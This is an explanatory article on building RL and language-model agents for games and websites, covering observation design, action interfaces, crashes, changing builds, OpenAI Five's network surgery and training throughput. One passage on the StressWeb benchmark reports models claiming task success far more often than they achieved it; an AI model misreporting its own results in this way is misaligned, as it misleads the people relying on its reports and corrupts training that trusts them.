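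The first uses 24 rays that spread out from the soldier in a full circle. Sestini and colleagues consider this dense enough to detect every obstacle within 10 metres. But neighbouring rays are 15 degrees apart, which leaves a gap of about 2.6 metres between them at that distance, so they could miss a thin post until the soldier comes closer.

The second is a map of 50 × 50 cells with the soldier at the centre. Each cell is labelled soldier, terrain, obstacle or destination. If the destination is off the map, it appears on the border to show its direction. When the game starts, the engine already works out where characters can walk. The team saved that result for the whole level, so the map takes little computation because each soldier just looks up the part around it.

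Casting the rays took about 27 microseconds, and building the map took about 14. The soldiers learned about equally well with either, judging by their average reward and how often they reached the destination within 500 steps. The time saved matters because gathering observations takes more computation than any other part of this game, including running the network. The map would probably save more time compared with a denser set of rays.

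According to Sestini and colleagues, the map leaves out multiple levels, vertical structures, uneven ground, moving obstacles and destruction. If one path runs over a bridge and another runs under it, a single cell cannot describe both. A map made at the start of the game would still show a wall that collapsed during the match, whereas a ray cast after the collapse would pass through the hole. The comparison only required soldiers to walk from one random point to another around obstacles, so the two methods might not perform equally well in a tall or collapsing building.

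### How GT Sophy learned to drive hundreds of cars

In February 2023, GT Sophy could drive four cars in Gran Turismo 7. By November it could drive more than 300, and Sony AI now puts the number at well over 500. Adding cars made it harder to choose what information to give the agent, because two cars at the same place and speed can respond differently to the same steering. The agent therefore needs a description of the car as well as its position and speed.

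Sony AI's *From Hypothesis to Reality* (2024), an interview with the team, explains how they chose that description. The game offered about 50 features per car, including weight, horsepower and length, but only some were useful. To find those, the researchers used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input influences a policy's output. The drivetrain, which determines which wheels the engine turns, was among the most important. Dry weight, the car's weight without fuel, was a poor guide to how a car behaves in a race.

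SHAP measures how strongly a policy reacts to an input, but a policy can react strongly to a misleading one. Staff at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game, also helped the researchers identify missing inputs and explained why the agent struggled with unusual vehicles such as the Tomahawk and the Kart. Even so, the 2023 release left out some cars that GT Sophy couldn't drive reliably.

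Even with the right features, an agent trained on many cars drove much worse in early experiments than agents each trained on only one. The team improved it by giving the fixed car data its own input channel. The network first processes what changes during a race, such as the positions of the car and its opponents, in a part that all cars share. It then adds the data about the particular car. This brought the agent's performance much closer to that of the single-car agents, presumably because most of what it learns about a bend or an opponent applies to any car.

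Late in testing, the team also found that GT Sophy sometimes spun and crashed when it had four or more cars in front of it, a situation that had rarely occurred in training. With a deadline approaching, they limited the number of cars the agent had to take into account, so that a crowded race looked more like the races it had trained on. This withheld accurate information from the agent, but it was a sensible fix because a policy can make little use of information it has never learned to handle. When time allowed, the researchers recorded situations that had gone wrong and recreated them in training.

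### Racing from the camera

GT Sophy receives the exact shape of the track and the opponents' positions from the game. Researchers at Sony later tried to do without this information. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that used a camera view and onboard measurements such as speed. The agent outperformed the best human drivers, but only with one car on the track. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to races against 19 opponents.

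One racing agent receives an image of just 64 × 64 pixels, along with its car's speed, acceleration, rotation and recent control inputs. Opposing cars often hide one another or disappear from view, so the agent's network has a memory that carries information from one step to the next. Without this memory, the agent could not overtake any cars.

Training used an actor network, which is the policy that drives the car, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward will follow. The algorithm uses these estimates to improve the actor. The critic is used only during training, so it can use information that the finished agent will never have. Lee and colleagues gave it 177 points along the edges of the track, covering about the next six seconds of driving, and the positions, speeds and accelerations of up to 14 nearby cars. When they limited the critic to local information, like the actor,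 the agent failed to win most of its test races.

This result refines the rule about rewards and observations. Information that explains a reward can help even if only the critic receives it, as long as the actor can infer enough from its own observations to choose good actions.

Lee and colleagues tested the agent on three tracks, starting from last place each time. On the narrow Tokyo track, it won by larger margins than a version of GT Sophy that they had trained for comparison. They think this is because the exact engine data given to GT Sophy represents each opponent as a moving point, without the direction the car is facing, which is visible in their agent's tiny image. On the Spa track the two agents were about equal, and on the Sarthe track GT Sophy had fewer collisions.

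These tests do not show how well the camera-based agent would cope with a changing game, because it drove one type of car per track, in fixed weather. Lee and colleagues analysed which pixels influenced its decisions and found that it often relied on treelines and the skyline to judge where it was on the track. New scenery or a night race could remove those cues even if the road stayed the same, while GT Sophy's track data would remain correct.

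### What a web agent reads

Web agents face a similar choice between pictures and data. *WEBSERV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses several ways of presenting a page to a language model. Raw HTML, the code a browser uses to build the page, includes so much invisible material that it can overwhelm the model. The accessibility tree, a labelled list of page elements for screen readers, is much shorter, but many websites label their elements badly or not at all.

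WEBSERV, a system built by Lu and colleagues, removes whatever a visitor to a web page could not see and marks the elements that a visitor could click. It finds some of these elements by checking whether the mouse pointer would turn into a hand over them. Without the marks, GPT-5's success rate on tasks in a shop's management system fell from 57.1 to 37.1 percent, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell from 62.9 to 34.3 percent. On tasks in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, Claude 4.5 Sonnet did slightly better without the marks, but every other model they report did worse.

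A better interface seems to help weaker models most. On the GitLab tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 10 percent of the time in an earlier study that used an accessibility tree, and 43.3 percent with WEBSERV. OpenAI's o3 scored 46.7 percent with both interfaces.

WEBSERV's text version loses the layout of the page. A grid of products becomes a plain list, so the agent cannot tell which items share a column. Lu and colleagues tried adding a screenshot and tested it on three groups of tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score rose on two groups and fell on the third, while Claude 4 Sonnet's rose on one, fell on another and stayed the same on the remaining one. Each change amounts to only one or two tasks, so it may be due to chance.

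### Controller inputs and high-level commands

Designers also have to choose what the agent can do. At one extreme it presses the same buttons as a player, and at the other it gives a command such as "talk to this character" and the game carries out the steps.

Electronic Arts' scripted test system, which also runs the helicopter agents, usually sends the game's internal actions directly instead of key presses. The same key may open a door in one place and start a vehicle in another, and the game already tracks which action applies. Where sending internal actions is unsuitable, the system looks up which key currently triggers the desired action and presses it.

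The helicopter agent outputs five values between −1 and 1, for throttle, pitch, yaw, roll and firing. The first four suit continuous control, since a pilot may want any amount of throttle. Firing is either on or off, so the game fires whenever the fifth value reaches 0.5. During training, the network produces an average and a standard deviation for each value, and the algorithm draws a random number from that distribution. With an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the helicopter would still fire in about 16 percent of steps, often enough for the agent to learn whether firing increases its reward.

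The camera-based racing agent has two continuous actions. One changes the steering angle by up to 3 degrees per decision. The other controls both throttle and brake, from full braking at −1 to full throttle at 1, so the agent can't press both pedals at once. The game changes gear automatically. These limits give the agent less to learn, but they rule out techniques that a human driver could use.

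Google's *Quickly Training Game-Playing Agents with Machine Learning* (Haller and Moraldo, 2021) proposed a standard way for studios to describe what an agent can see and do. Its interface uses concepts that game developers already use, such as objects, positions, rays, buttons and joysticks. A developer describes a game in a few lines of code, and the system builds a suitable neural network. The system also automatically converts positions into distances and directions from the character's point of view, much as Gillberg and colleagues did by hand for the helicopters.

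Haller and Moraldo rejected pixels as input because learning from them takes too much data. They also rejected reinforcement learning because a single running copy of a game could not supply enough experience in a reasonable time. Instead, their agents learned by imitating a developer, who could pick up the controller at any moment to correct them. Training often took less than an hour.

Google released an open-source library to demonstrate the system, but it is unclear whether any studio adopted it. Electronic Arts trained its helicopters with in-house software, and a more recent project at Riot Games took its commands from Mindcraft, an open-source system for Minecraft. The idea of giving agents game concepts instead of pixels has lasted, but each of these teams built its own version.

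The Riot project is Buddy, a test agent that Maniar and Banatt built from an ordinary language model without further training. It plays Dogwood, an unpublished role-playing game made for research. Buddy reads the game's internal data and gives commands such as "talk to this character". The game then finds the character, walks Buddy there and opens the conversation. Maniar and Banatt chose this design because a studio can easily provide the data. Buddy can also request a screenshot, and usually does so when it gets stuck.

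High-level commands can hide faults that a player would notice. If an agent chooses a line of dialogue by number, the test will pass even if the button for that line is missing from the screen. Maniar and Banatt accept this in exchange for lower cost and faster tests. That seems reasonable for a studio that mainly wants to know whether a quest can be completed, but the studio would need other tests for its menus and controls.

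### When the program does not wait

A research simulator pauses until the agent calls `step`, but a commercial game keeps running while the agent chooses its next action. On the Sarthe track, cars reach 340 kilometres per hour, at which speed they travel more than 9 metres in a tenth of a second.

Lee and colleagues' agent makes ten decisions per second in a game that runs at 60 frames per second. Between decisions, the game holds the throttle steady and moves the steering gradually to its new angle. The goalkeeper in EA SPORTS FC 25 acts once every five frames. Acting less often saves computation and makes distant rewards easier to learn from, because training discounts a reward once for each decision that comes before it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward five seconds away keeps about 60 percent of its value at ten decisions per second, but only about 5 percent at 60. But the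 agent also reacts more slowly, because it cannot respond to an event until its next decision.

Delays can also make training differ from the finished game. Lee and colleagues paused the game until each action arrived, because images took time to travel across a network. This kept training consistent, but a policy trained only in a paused game has not learned to act on outdated images. If the finished game does not pause, the car will have moved on by the time the policy's action takes effect.

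The problem is greater for language models, which can take seconds to respond. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 170 tasks in 34 browser games and paused each game while the model produced its response, which measures the quality of a decision separately from its speed. It also includes a version that never pauses, because in a real game a character may fall off a platform during a two-second delay. A good score in the paused version therefore doesn't show that a model could play the game as people do.

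### Actions that fail or cannot be undone

In the paddle game, "up" always moves the paddle up unless it is already at the edge. In a large program, a command may have no effect, and the agent may not find out. For example, a character on its way to a shop can get stuck behind a wall. Buddy's software therefore waits for each action to finish, then reports whether it succeeded and the new state of the game.

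Many websites update part of a page without reloading it, while many agent systems wait for a fixed time or for a complete reload. The agent may then receive the old page and conclude that its click did nothing. Lu and colleagues avoid this by monitoring the page's network traffic. Their system returns the next observation only after traffic has stopped for a short period, such as half a second, and reports an error if traffic never stops.

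A missed update is especially dangerous if an action can't be undone. Suppose an agent clicks "buy" and the page it sees hasn't changed yet. Clicking again is a sensible response to a failed click, but it could place a second order if the first click worked. In a simulator, a reset would cancel both orders, but on a live site someone has to contact the shop.

The simplest protection is to leave payment out of the agent's actions or require a person to approve it. Either works regardless of how well the agent has learned, but the agent can't then finish a purchase alone. Lu and colleagues used copies of websites that they could reset, and company lawyers ruled out large-scale tests on live commercial sites because of the sites' terms of service. Their results therefore don't show how often an agent would make a costly mistake on a live site.

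Game testers, by contrast, want agents to take irreversible actions before players do. Maniar and Banatt planted 48 faults in Dogwood's quests to see which ones an agent would find. One category covers actions that the game permits but that leave the player stuck, such as destroying an object a quest requires.

### Screen, keyboard and mouse

Connecting an agent to a program takes a lot of work, and each new game requires repeating much of it. *Game-TARS* (2025) argues that agents should avoid this work by using the same interface as people. Almost every program already shows its output on a screen and accepts a keyboard and mouse, so an agent that masters this interface could in principle operate any game or desktop program without modification.

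General-purpose agents have made this argument more convincing. *NitroGen* (2026) describes an agent that learned to imitate players from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. In games it had not encountered, its success rate was up to 52 percent higher than that of a model trained from scratch, a relative gain that would, for example, raise a 25 percent success rate to 38 percent. Maniar and Banatt point to Lumine, which pursues long objectives in the commercial game Genshin Impact with keyboard and mouse and also transfers to other games. They consider it better suited than Buddy to games that depend on fast reactions, although it required special training.

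Direct comparisons give conflicting results. Ouyang and colleagues tested five models with raw keyboard and mouse actions and again with named actions such as "jump". The difference was never more than about one percentage point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 19.4 percent of tasks with raw controls and 20.6 percent with named actions. Novice human players completed 55.3 percent, a gap that the form of the commands does not explain.

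*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) reports a similar result outside games. Aggarwal and Welleck gave the same model either a screen or a text interface for four tasks, such as finding a place in a 3D building and marking objects in a video. The scores with the two interfaces were within four points of each other, and the model did better with the screen in two of the four tasks.

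*ASIL* (Xie and Chen, 2026) instead found a large difference in success rates between two interfaces. It tested agents on 380 tasks in 15 desktop programs, including the image editor GIMP and the office suite LibreOffice. One interface supplied screenshots and accepted clicks and key presses, while the other supplied the program's internal state as text and accepted commands such as "set this value". GPT-5.4 completed 81.6 percent of tasks with the text interface and 6.6 percent with the screenshot interface. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 81.2 and 26.6 percent, respectively.

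Only the text version included hints about what would count as success, so the comparison was not entirely fair. But the hints probably explain little of the gap. In a smaller test with the text interface, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of 30 tasks with hints and 26 without.

A more likely explanation is that the studies changed different things. In GameWorld, both kinds of agent received screenshots, and each named action matched one keyboard or mouse command. Aggarwal and Welleck also offered the same operations through both interfaces. In ASIL, a single command could replace a long series of clicks, and the text included settings that were not visible on the screen. Its agents needed fewer than five actions per task on average, which left fewer chances for mistakes. A custom interface therefore seems to help when it shortens the task or reveals missing information, and much less when it only renames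 the same operations.

Access to a program's internals does not guarantee this benefit. On 60 LibreOffice tasks, ASIL scored 28 to 38 points higher than LibreOffice's own programming interface, even though that interface exposes everything the program can automate. ASIL's advantage on these tasks came from how it organized the information and commands.

Even agents that use the screen often depend on other custom work. Aggarwal and Welleck had to build a program with a screen and controls for each of their four tasks. Ouyang and colleagues connected their scoring system to 233 internal values across the 34 games, because screenshots don't reliably show whether a player has reached a goal. Reinforcement learning needs such a score throughout training, so a studio that gives its agent only a screen and a keyboard would still need a way to calculate rewards and restart the game.

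When a program offers both structured commands and a screen interface, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends using the commands where they are adequate and the screen for everything else. *Tactile* (2026) applies a similar order on desktop computers. It first uses the operating system's accessibility data where a program provides it, then text recognition, and uses the image when the program exposes no usable structure.

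Agents that can either click on the screen or call ready-made tools do not necessarily choose well between them. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) describes a test in which a model with both options called a tool in fewer than one task in five. In the media player VLC, tools could have handled 16 of 17 tasks, but the model never used one. Reinforcement learning changed how readily the model chose tools, but not how well it used them.

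## Software that changes and crashes during training

Research simulators rarely crash, and their rules stay fixed during an experiment. But a game under development may crash in the middle of an episode, features may stop working, and the next build may change the physics. The learning algorithm cannot distinguish these faults and changes from the results of the agent's actions, so the agent learns from them too.

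### What a crash teaches the agent

Training code is normally written to handle episodes that end because the task is over or because they reach a step limit. If the software crashes partway through an episode instead, nobody knows how the episode would have ended, but the training code still has to record a result or discard the episode.

Suppose a helicopter agent has to reach a waypoint on the far side of a lake. It earns 10 points for arriving and loses 2 for the time spent crossing the lake or 3 for the time spent flying around it, so crossing is worth 8 points and going around is worth 7. But a bug in the current build's water effects crashes the game on one crossing in ten. The training code cannot distinguish a crashed game from a crashed helicopter and records −10 for both. Crossing now earns an average of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−10) = 6.2 points, less than the 7 for going around, so the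 agent learns to avoid the lake even though flying over water is harmless.

An agent that has stopped crossing the lake may never learn that a programmer has fixed the water effects, because it collects almost no experience there. If its job is to test the game, it will also avoid the place testers most need it to check.

Discarding crashed episodes would restore the value of crossing to 8 points, but it can hide the agent's mistakes. If the agent causes the crash, for example by firing until the game runs out of memory, discarding those episodes removes the only evidence against firing that much.

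*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes training a language model in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that the agent operates by writing code. When the agent crashed its own environment, for instance with an infinite loop, the attempt counted as a failure. The training code dropped an attempt only if the server appeared to be at fault, such as when another attempt on the same machine had used up the memory.

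Before calculating any scores, the code dropped attempts that ended in a server crash. The algorithm compares each of 32 attempts at a task with the group's average, so counting even one crash as a failure changes the credit that all the other attempts receive. If 16 attempts succeed, 8 fail and 8 end in a crash, the success rate is 16 out of 24 valid attempts, or 67 percent. Counting the crashes as failures lowers the rate to 50 percent and gives each success too much credit.

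Before the team stabilized its server, training runs levelled off at about 47 percent of tasks completed. Comparable runs afterwards reached 73 to 74 percent. Sorting the crashes may explain only part of this gain, because the server also lost fewer episodes and the team did not log the number of dropped attempts. Still, few changes to a learning algorithm improve results this much.

An environment can also return a wrong score without crashing. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, traces a significant share of training failures to the environment rather than the algorithm. In one case, settings applied at the start of a session overrode the system's own settings, so some programs that checked the agent's work read the wrong values and returned wrong results. These faults were rare and hard to reproduce, but they corrupted the reward whenever they occurred.

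Resuming a crashed episode from a saved point can cause a different error. *Belayer* (2026), which presents a recovery system for language-model agents, stresses that the agent's record of events and the state of the environment must return to the same moment. Otherwise the agent might remember creating a file that no longer exists, and it would learn something false about how files work from its next steps.

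Agents can tolerate some failures during training. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to plan trips with search tools. They made tool calls fail at random during training, then tested the model with tools that always worked. Failure rates of up to 5 percent did little harm, but at 10 percent the model learned more slowly and completed clearly fewer tasks.

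Even these failure rates disrupt many attempts, because each attempt involves several tool calls. The demonstrations from which the model first learned contained about nine calls each. With nine calls, a 5 percent failure rate disrupts 37 percent of attempts, and a 10 percent rate disrupts 61 percent. The failures in the experiment were milder than a crash, because every failed call returned a clear error message and the attempt could continue.

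### Broken actions and outdated experience

If a bug disables an action, the agent learns that the action is useless. Suppose an agent attacks in 20 percent of its steps, but attacks do nothing in this week's build. Each attack wastes a step, so training might reduce attacks to 0.1 percent of steps. When the next build fixes the bug, the agent will attack 200 times less often than before, so it will be slow to discover that attacks work again.

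Changing a parameter causes problems for any method that reuses old experience. Gillberg and colleagues tried two learning algorithms on their helicopters. PPO discards its data after each policy update, while SAC stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, so it needs fewer new ones. If designers make the engine more powerful, SAC's stored steps will still describe the old helicopter, and the agent will keep learning from flights the new one could not make. The team chose PPO because SAC gave less stable results, not because of this problem.

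Recorded demonstrations go out of date in the same way. Gillberg and colleagues briefly explored learning from human pilots, but the helicopters were still too hard for people to fly, and any later change to the game would have made the recordings obsolete. A team that reuses experience should at least record which build each step came from, so it can delete the steps that no longer apply.

### What game developers reported in 2020 and 2026

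An interview study by Jacob and colleagues at Microsoft Research shows which of these faults engineers met in practice. Seven of the 17 participants worked for large studios, four for independent studios and six for industrial laboratories. The interviews followed a loose set of questions and produced more than 21 hours of audio. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

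The complaints about stability came from the reinforcement-learning engineers, who made up five of the six laboratory participants. Jacob and colleagues list several faults in the unfinished games these engineers received:

- Memory leaks, in which a program keeps memory it no longer needs until none is left. Someone who plays for an hour may never notice a leak that ends a training run lasting several days.
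- Network synchronization bugs, which make connected copies of a game disagree. An agent may then observe an event that never took place on the server.
- Player attacks that did not work, which left the engineers unable to train that part of the agent's behaviour.

The engineers' own training systems also caused problems. They first used Kubernetes, a general tool for managing programs in data centres, to spread training over many machines, but it was too complex. Its replacement, a library built for reinforcement learning, worked better but had bugs that disrupted training. Rented cloud machines also failed or could not be set up properly. The study does not report how many engineers had each problem or how often. Because its sample relied on personal referrals, it also could not show how common the problems were across the industry.

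The complaints about unfinished games still apply. Sestini and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that games in development can change daily and are "inherently unstable, and prone to crashes". They could not train in a simplified copy of the football game, because the goalkeeper has to work with the game's other systems. They aimed instead for training that finishes overnight, since updates may force a team to retrain the same agent from scratch several times. Neither paper includes a count of crashes, so comparing them cannot show whether games have become more stable.

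Constant change is also a reason to use reinforcement learning. Designers of Battlefield 2042 kept adjusting how its helicopters flew, and programmers lacked the time to rewrite the scripted controls to match. Gillberg and colleagues hoped that retraining an agent would take less work. Scripted agents also fail when their surroundings change. In an interview, one engineer told Jacob and colleagues about a huge monster that designers had moved to a map built for small creatures. It stood still because it could not reach the player. A programmer could fix this by adding a rule, but a learned policy has no single line of code to edit.

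### Training on a stable branch

Gillberg and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to train agents directly in a game's main code while keeping up with every change. They advise teams to create a branch from the most stable build available. A branch is a separate copy of the code that receives other people's changes only when the team accepts them, so the game's rules stay fixed while the team works out the agent's observations and rewards. The drawback is that the agent trains on an increasingly outdated version of the game, and any bug in that build remains until someone fixes it in the branch.

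One recommendation is to accept software updates only after the agent has trained successfully. By then the team knows what normal progress looks like, so if the reward suddenly falls after an update, the update is the likely cause. But the longer the team waits, the more changes arrive together, and the harder it is to find the one that broke training. The updates may also conflict with code the team has added to connect the agent to the software.

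After the first success, the team should keep testing the training set-up for as long as the game keeps changing. This takes computing time and somebody's attention even in weeks when nothing breaks. A quick test could send each action to the game and check that the observation changes as expected, which would reveal a broken attack before the agent spent a night of training learning to avoid it. When a change requires a new policy, the team may have to adjust the algorithm's settings, the observations and the rewards, or record new demonstrations, as well as rerun the training.

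Gillberg and colleagues warn that problems that are easy to solve early in production can become virtually impossible to solve later, yet the game is least stable early on. They worked around this by first building a simple prototype in another game engine, with the same controls but different flight physics. This let them choose observations, rewards and a network design before the real game was ready. However, they had to build and maintain an extra environment, and the policy trained in it would never be used in the product.

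### How OpenAI Five survived updates to Dota 2

Retraining after every important change is impractical when training takes months. OpenAI faced this problem with OpenAI Five, an agent that plays Dota 2. In this game, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Copies of one neural network control all five heroes on the agent's team. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a ten-month training run that began in June 2018, during which the network beat the world champions.

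The game's publisher, Valve, released new versions during that time, and the researchers kept adding inputs, actions and items that they had left out at first. Instead of restarting training, they altered the trained network to fit each change, a method they called surgery. They performed more than twenty surgeries, about one every two weeks, and made many unsuccessful attempts. The paper's dated list of major changes has 15 entries, some covering several changes. Only three are new versions of Dota 2, so most of the changes came from the project itself.

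The aim of surgery is a new network that plays exactly as the old one did. Suppose a new build of the paddle game adds spin to the ball, so the network needs a seventh input. A unit in its first layer used to add up six weighted inputs:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

After surgery, it also adds w₇x₇, where x₇ is the spin. If w₇ starts at 0, the result is the same as before for any spin, so the agent loses no skill. Training can then move w₇ away from 0 if the spin is useful. A random w₇ would disturb every decision, and the resulting bad play would cause large corrections that destroy what the network had learned.

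Other operations could not preserve the behaviour exactly. When the researchers doubled the size of the network's memory, they could not set the new weights to zero, because the new units would have stayed identical throughout training. They used small random values instead, and chose the largest that did not noticeably weaken the agent. Removing inputs was also difficult, so the team left some obsolete ones in place and fixed them at constant values. After each surgery, the network played for several hours without learning, to let the training system settle.

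A network that behaves as before may still play badly when the game's rules change. With some new versions of Dota 2, the old policy played well enough to adapt by itself. Wherever possible, though, the researchers introduced a change gradually, raising the share of training games that included it from none to all. If the agent got worse, they went back and tried again more slowly.

They learned the value of this from buyback, an action that lets a player pay to revive a dead hero immediately. A script controlled buyback at first. When the network took over all at once, it used buyback badly, and the agent began adapting its whole strategy to games in which every player misused the action. The agent might have recovered eventually, but only by repeating a great deal of expensive training.

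To see how much time surgery had saved, Berner and colleagues trained a second network from scratch on the final version of the game, which took two months. Doing this after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months, whereas the project lasted ten. They call this comparison naive because they would probably have made fewer changes without surgery. But surgery let them move to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against the world champions, when there was too little time to retrain from scratch.

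The second network used about a fifth of the computing power and won more than 98 percent of its games against the original. Surgery had let the project continue, but it produced a weaker agent than training from scratch did. A studio with a finished game would do better to train once on the final version, if it could wait that long.

Surgery also requires skilled work. In a companion paper, *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) explain that people had relied on rules of thumb and manual labour to decide which parts of a network to keep. Their tool traces which inputs affect which weights. When they added 12 new inputs per hero to the network from the championship match, the tool transferred 98.68 percent of the weights automatically, and its faster version took 38 seconds. But the tool only matches old weights to new positions, so the agent still has to learn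 any new rules by playing.

Frequent updates also made progress harder to measure. The researchers rated each network by its results against older ones, but they all had to play on the latest version of Dota 2. The older networks had never trained on that version, so part of a newer network's higher rating came from its familiarity with the new rules.

At least one other team has used the method. *Building Open-Ended Embodied Agent via Language-Policy Bidirectional Adaptation* (2024) describes surgery on an agent whose game gained characters, skills and weapons during training. For Electronic Arts' smaller agents, which can retrain overnight, surgery would probably save too little time to justify the work. Surgery makes most sense when training takes much longer than the interval between changes, as it did for OpenAI Five.

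### Websites that change under the agent

A web agent's owner usually cannot branch from a stable build, because someone else runs the site and changes it without notice. For *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten artificial websites with 149 tasks to measure how much some common disturbances affect agents. They tested eight language models on each task, first on a clean site and then under six kinds of disturbance. Scripts checked how many milestones the agent reached, such as opening the right page or filling in a form correctly.

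| Condition | What changes | Milestones reached, average of eight models | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 53.9% | – |
| Noise | The page's code contains decoys, hidden elements and broken-up text | 49.8% | 4 |
| Failed actions | Clicks and typing fail at random, with a probability of 35 percent | 46.1% | 8 |
| Changed layout | Elements move, rotate or change size | 45.8% | 8 |
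| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task and need different responses | 43.0% | 11 |
| New click rule, explained | Some buttons need a double click, and the page explains this | 31.3% | 23 |
| New click rule, unexplained | The same change without an explanation | 26.2% | 28 |

The clean average is calculated from the models' individual scores and differs slightly from the 54.3 percent in the paper's text. Scores are the percentage of milestones reached, so an agent can score well without finishing a task.

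Changes in appearance hurt the models' performance much less than changes in what a click does. A single click on an affected button only selected it, a sign that something more was needed, but the models often repeated the same action or gave up. People completed every task in every condition. When some actions failed, they needed 10.3 steps on average, compared with 7 on the clean sites. Repeating each failed action until it worked would take 7 / 0.65 = 10.8 steps, so anyone who checked whether a click had worked could easily overcome the failures.

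The models' reports of their own success were also unreliable. In the worst case, models reported success 5.3 times as often as they achieved it. Training that relied on such reports would reward the agent for stopping early.

Bai and colleagues tested finished models without training any on the disturbed sites, so the results do not show how instability affects learning or whether training on such sites would help. The models were older ones, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and newer models may cope better. The benchmark also applied disturbances one at a time, while real sites can combine several.

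The benchmark does not directly test slow loading or the blocking of automated visitors, although Bai and colleagues mention delayed updates and anti-crawling measures as reasons for building it. The noise condition imitates some of the clutter that such measures leave in a page's code, but it never blocks the agent. For training, a blocked visit resembles a server crash, because the attempt then fails whatever the agent does. If the site blocks visitors who click quickly, the agent's speed may have caused the block. But if the site blocks the whole data centre's address, recording the attempt as a failure would teach the agent to avoid whatever it was doing at the time.

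## The cost of gathering enough experience

An agent needs a great deal of practice even in a game that never crashes or changes. How long this takes depends partly on throughput, the number of steps that training collects per second. The table shows how long ten million steps take at three rates.

| Environment | Steps per second | Time for ten million steps |
|---|---|---|
| A commercial game, in one engineer's first experiment | 5 | 23 days |
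| EA SPORTS FC 25 | 120 | 23 hours |
| Simple research games in PufferLib 2.0 | 1,000,000 | 10 seconds |

At five steps per second, ten million steps take about 23 days. The engineer who reported this rate to Jacob and colleagues expected to wait weeks before the agent learned anything meaningful.

PufferLib is a free library of tools and games for reinforcement-learning research, unrelated to the Puffer streaming site. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) reports that the games alone, without any learning, run at a million steps per second on one processor core. Training ran at 300,000 to 1.2 million steps per second on one graphics card, so ten million steps took 8 to 33 seconds.

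Newer research software is faster still. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026) reports training on a rewritten version of Pong at 35.5 million steps per second, or ten million steps in less than a third of a second. PufferAI, which develops PufferLib, says the current version can train a policy for the game Breakout in under a second. More complex simulators can also be fast. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a driving simulator that trains agents at 300,000 steps per second.

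This speed lets researchers run experiments that no studio could repeat in its own game. The largest that Suarez mentions trained agents for 640 billion steps in 80 hours on six graphics cards. At the football game's 120 steps per second, the same training would have taken about 169 years.

Some research environments are slow, though. Suarez measured 700 steps per second for Pokémon Red and 320 for Crafter, a small survival game, each on one processor core. But a researcher can run a copy on every core of a large machine, while Electronic Arts ran only five copies of its football game on a powerful desktop computer.

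### Why a product cannot simply run faster

Sestini and colleagues trained their agents on a version of the football game with simpler graphics and no frame-rate limit. Each of the five copies ran at up to 120 frames per second. At one action every five frames, that gives 24 steps per second per copy, or 120 across all five. A single game at the normal 60 frames per second would produce 12, so the set-up gathers experience about ten times as fast as ordinary play.

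To gather experience faster, teams often start by trying to avoid rendering images. In Neural MMO, a research game with hundreds of characters, reading the game's data directly is 1,000 times faster than rendering it, according to Suarez. A commercial game may not separate its data from its rendering as cleanly, because its developers wrote it to show images to people.

Speeding up the game's clock can also break its physics. When Gillberg and colleagues tried this in Battlefield 2042, parked helicopters fell through the ground at the start of training. They blame the physics engine's collision checks but don't give the exact mechanism. A common cause is that the engine moves time forward in steps and checks for collisions after each one. At 60 checks per second, an object moving at 10 metres per second travels 17 centimetres between checks. If the game runs ten times faster with the same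 number of checks, that distance grows to 1.7 metres, and the object may pass through a thin floor. Even a parked helicopter can sink, because gravity pulls it down in every step and the engine has to push it back up. Running more checks keeps the physics accurate but needs more computing power.

Running more copies of the software at once gathers experience faster, but it can require special hardware. Sony trained GT Sophy on PlayStation consoles, so each extra copy needed another console. A company that trains an agent on someone else's software may also have to pay for a licence for every copy.

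How quickly agents gather experience also depends on how many of them each copy of the game can hold. A multiplayer game already supports dozens of players, so dozens of agents can share one running copy. A single-player game such as Dead Space supports only one, and adding more would take extra engineering.

### Many agents at once

Electronic Arts' training software keeps the policy on a central server. Each copy of the game sends its agents' observations and rewards to the server, which calculates all the actions together and sends them back. The server also trains the policy on the collected steps. The number of agents the server can handle at once varies greatly between games.

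| Game | Running at once | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Battlefield 2042 | 250 agents on five game servers | Multiplayer game, with about 50 agents per server |
| Dead Space | 7 agents | Single-player game |
| Battlefield 6 | Up to 240 agents | Multiplayer server version that draws no graphics |
| EA SPORTS FC 25 | 5 copies | The goalkeeper has to train in the full game |
| Gran Turismo | More than 1,000 PlayStation 4 consoles, shared between experiments | Sony's own data centres |

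If every agent made ten decisions per second, 250 agents would collect ten million steps in 67 minutes, while seven would need about 40 hours. The actual rates may differ, but the example shows how much a game's design can affect training time. Gillberg and colleagues could also run many more helicopters on the flat test range.

The first racing experiments in Gran Turismo ran on a handful of PlayStations connected to local networks. In January 2021, Sony AI began using Dart, a training system that linked its learning software to consoles in Sony's data centres. Dart is asynchronous, so the consoles can keep running the game while the learning software updates the policy. More than 1,000 consoles eventually became available, and the researchers used them to explore several ideas in parallel, though no single agent necessarily trained on all of them.

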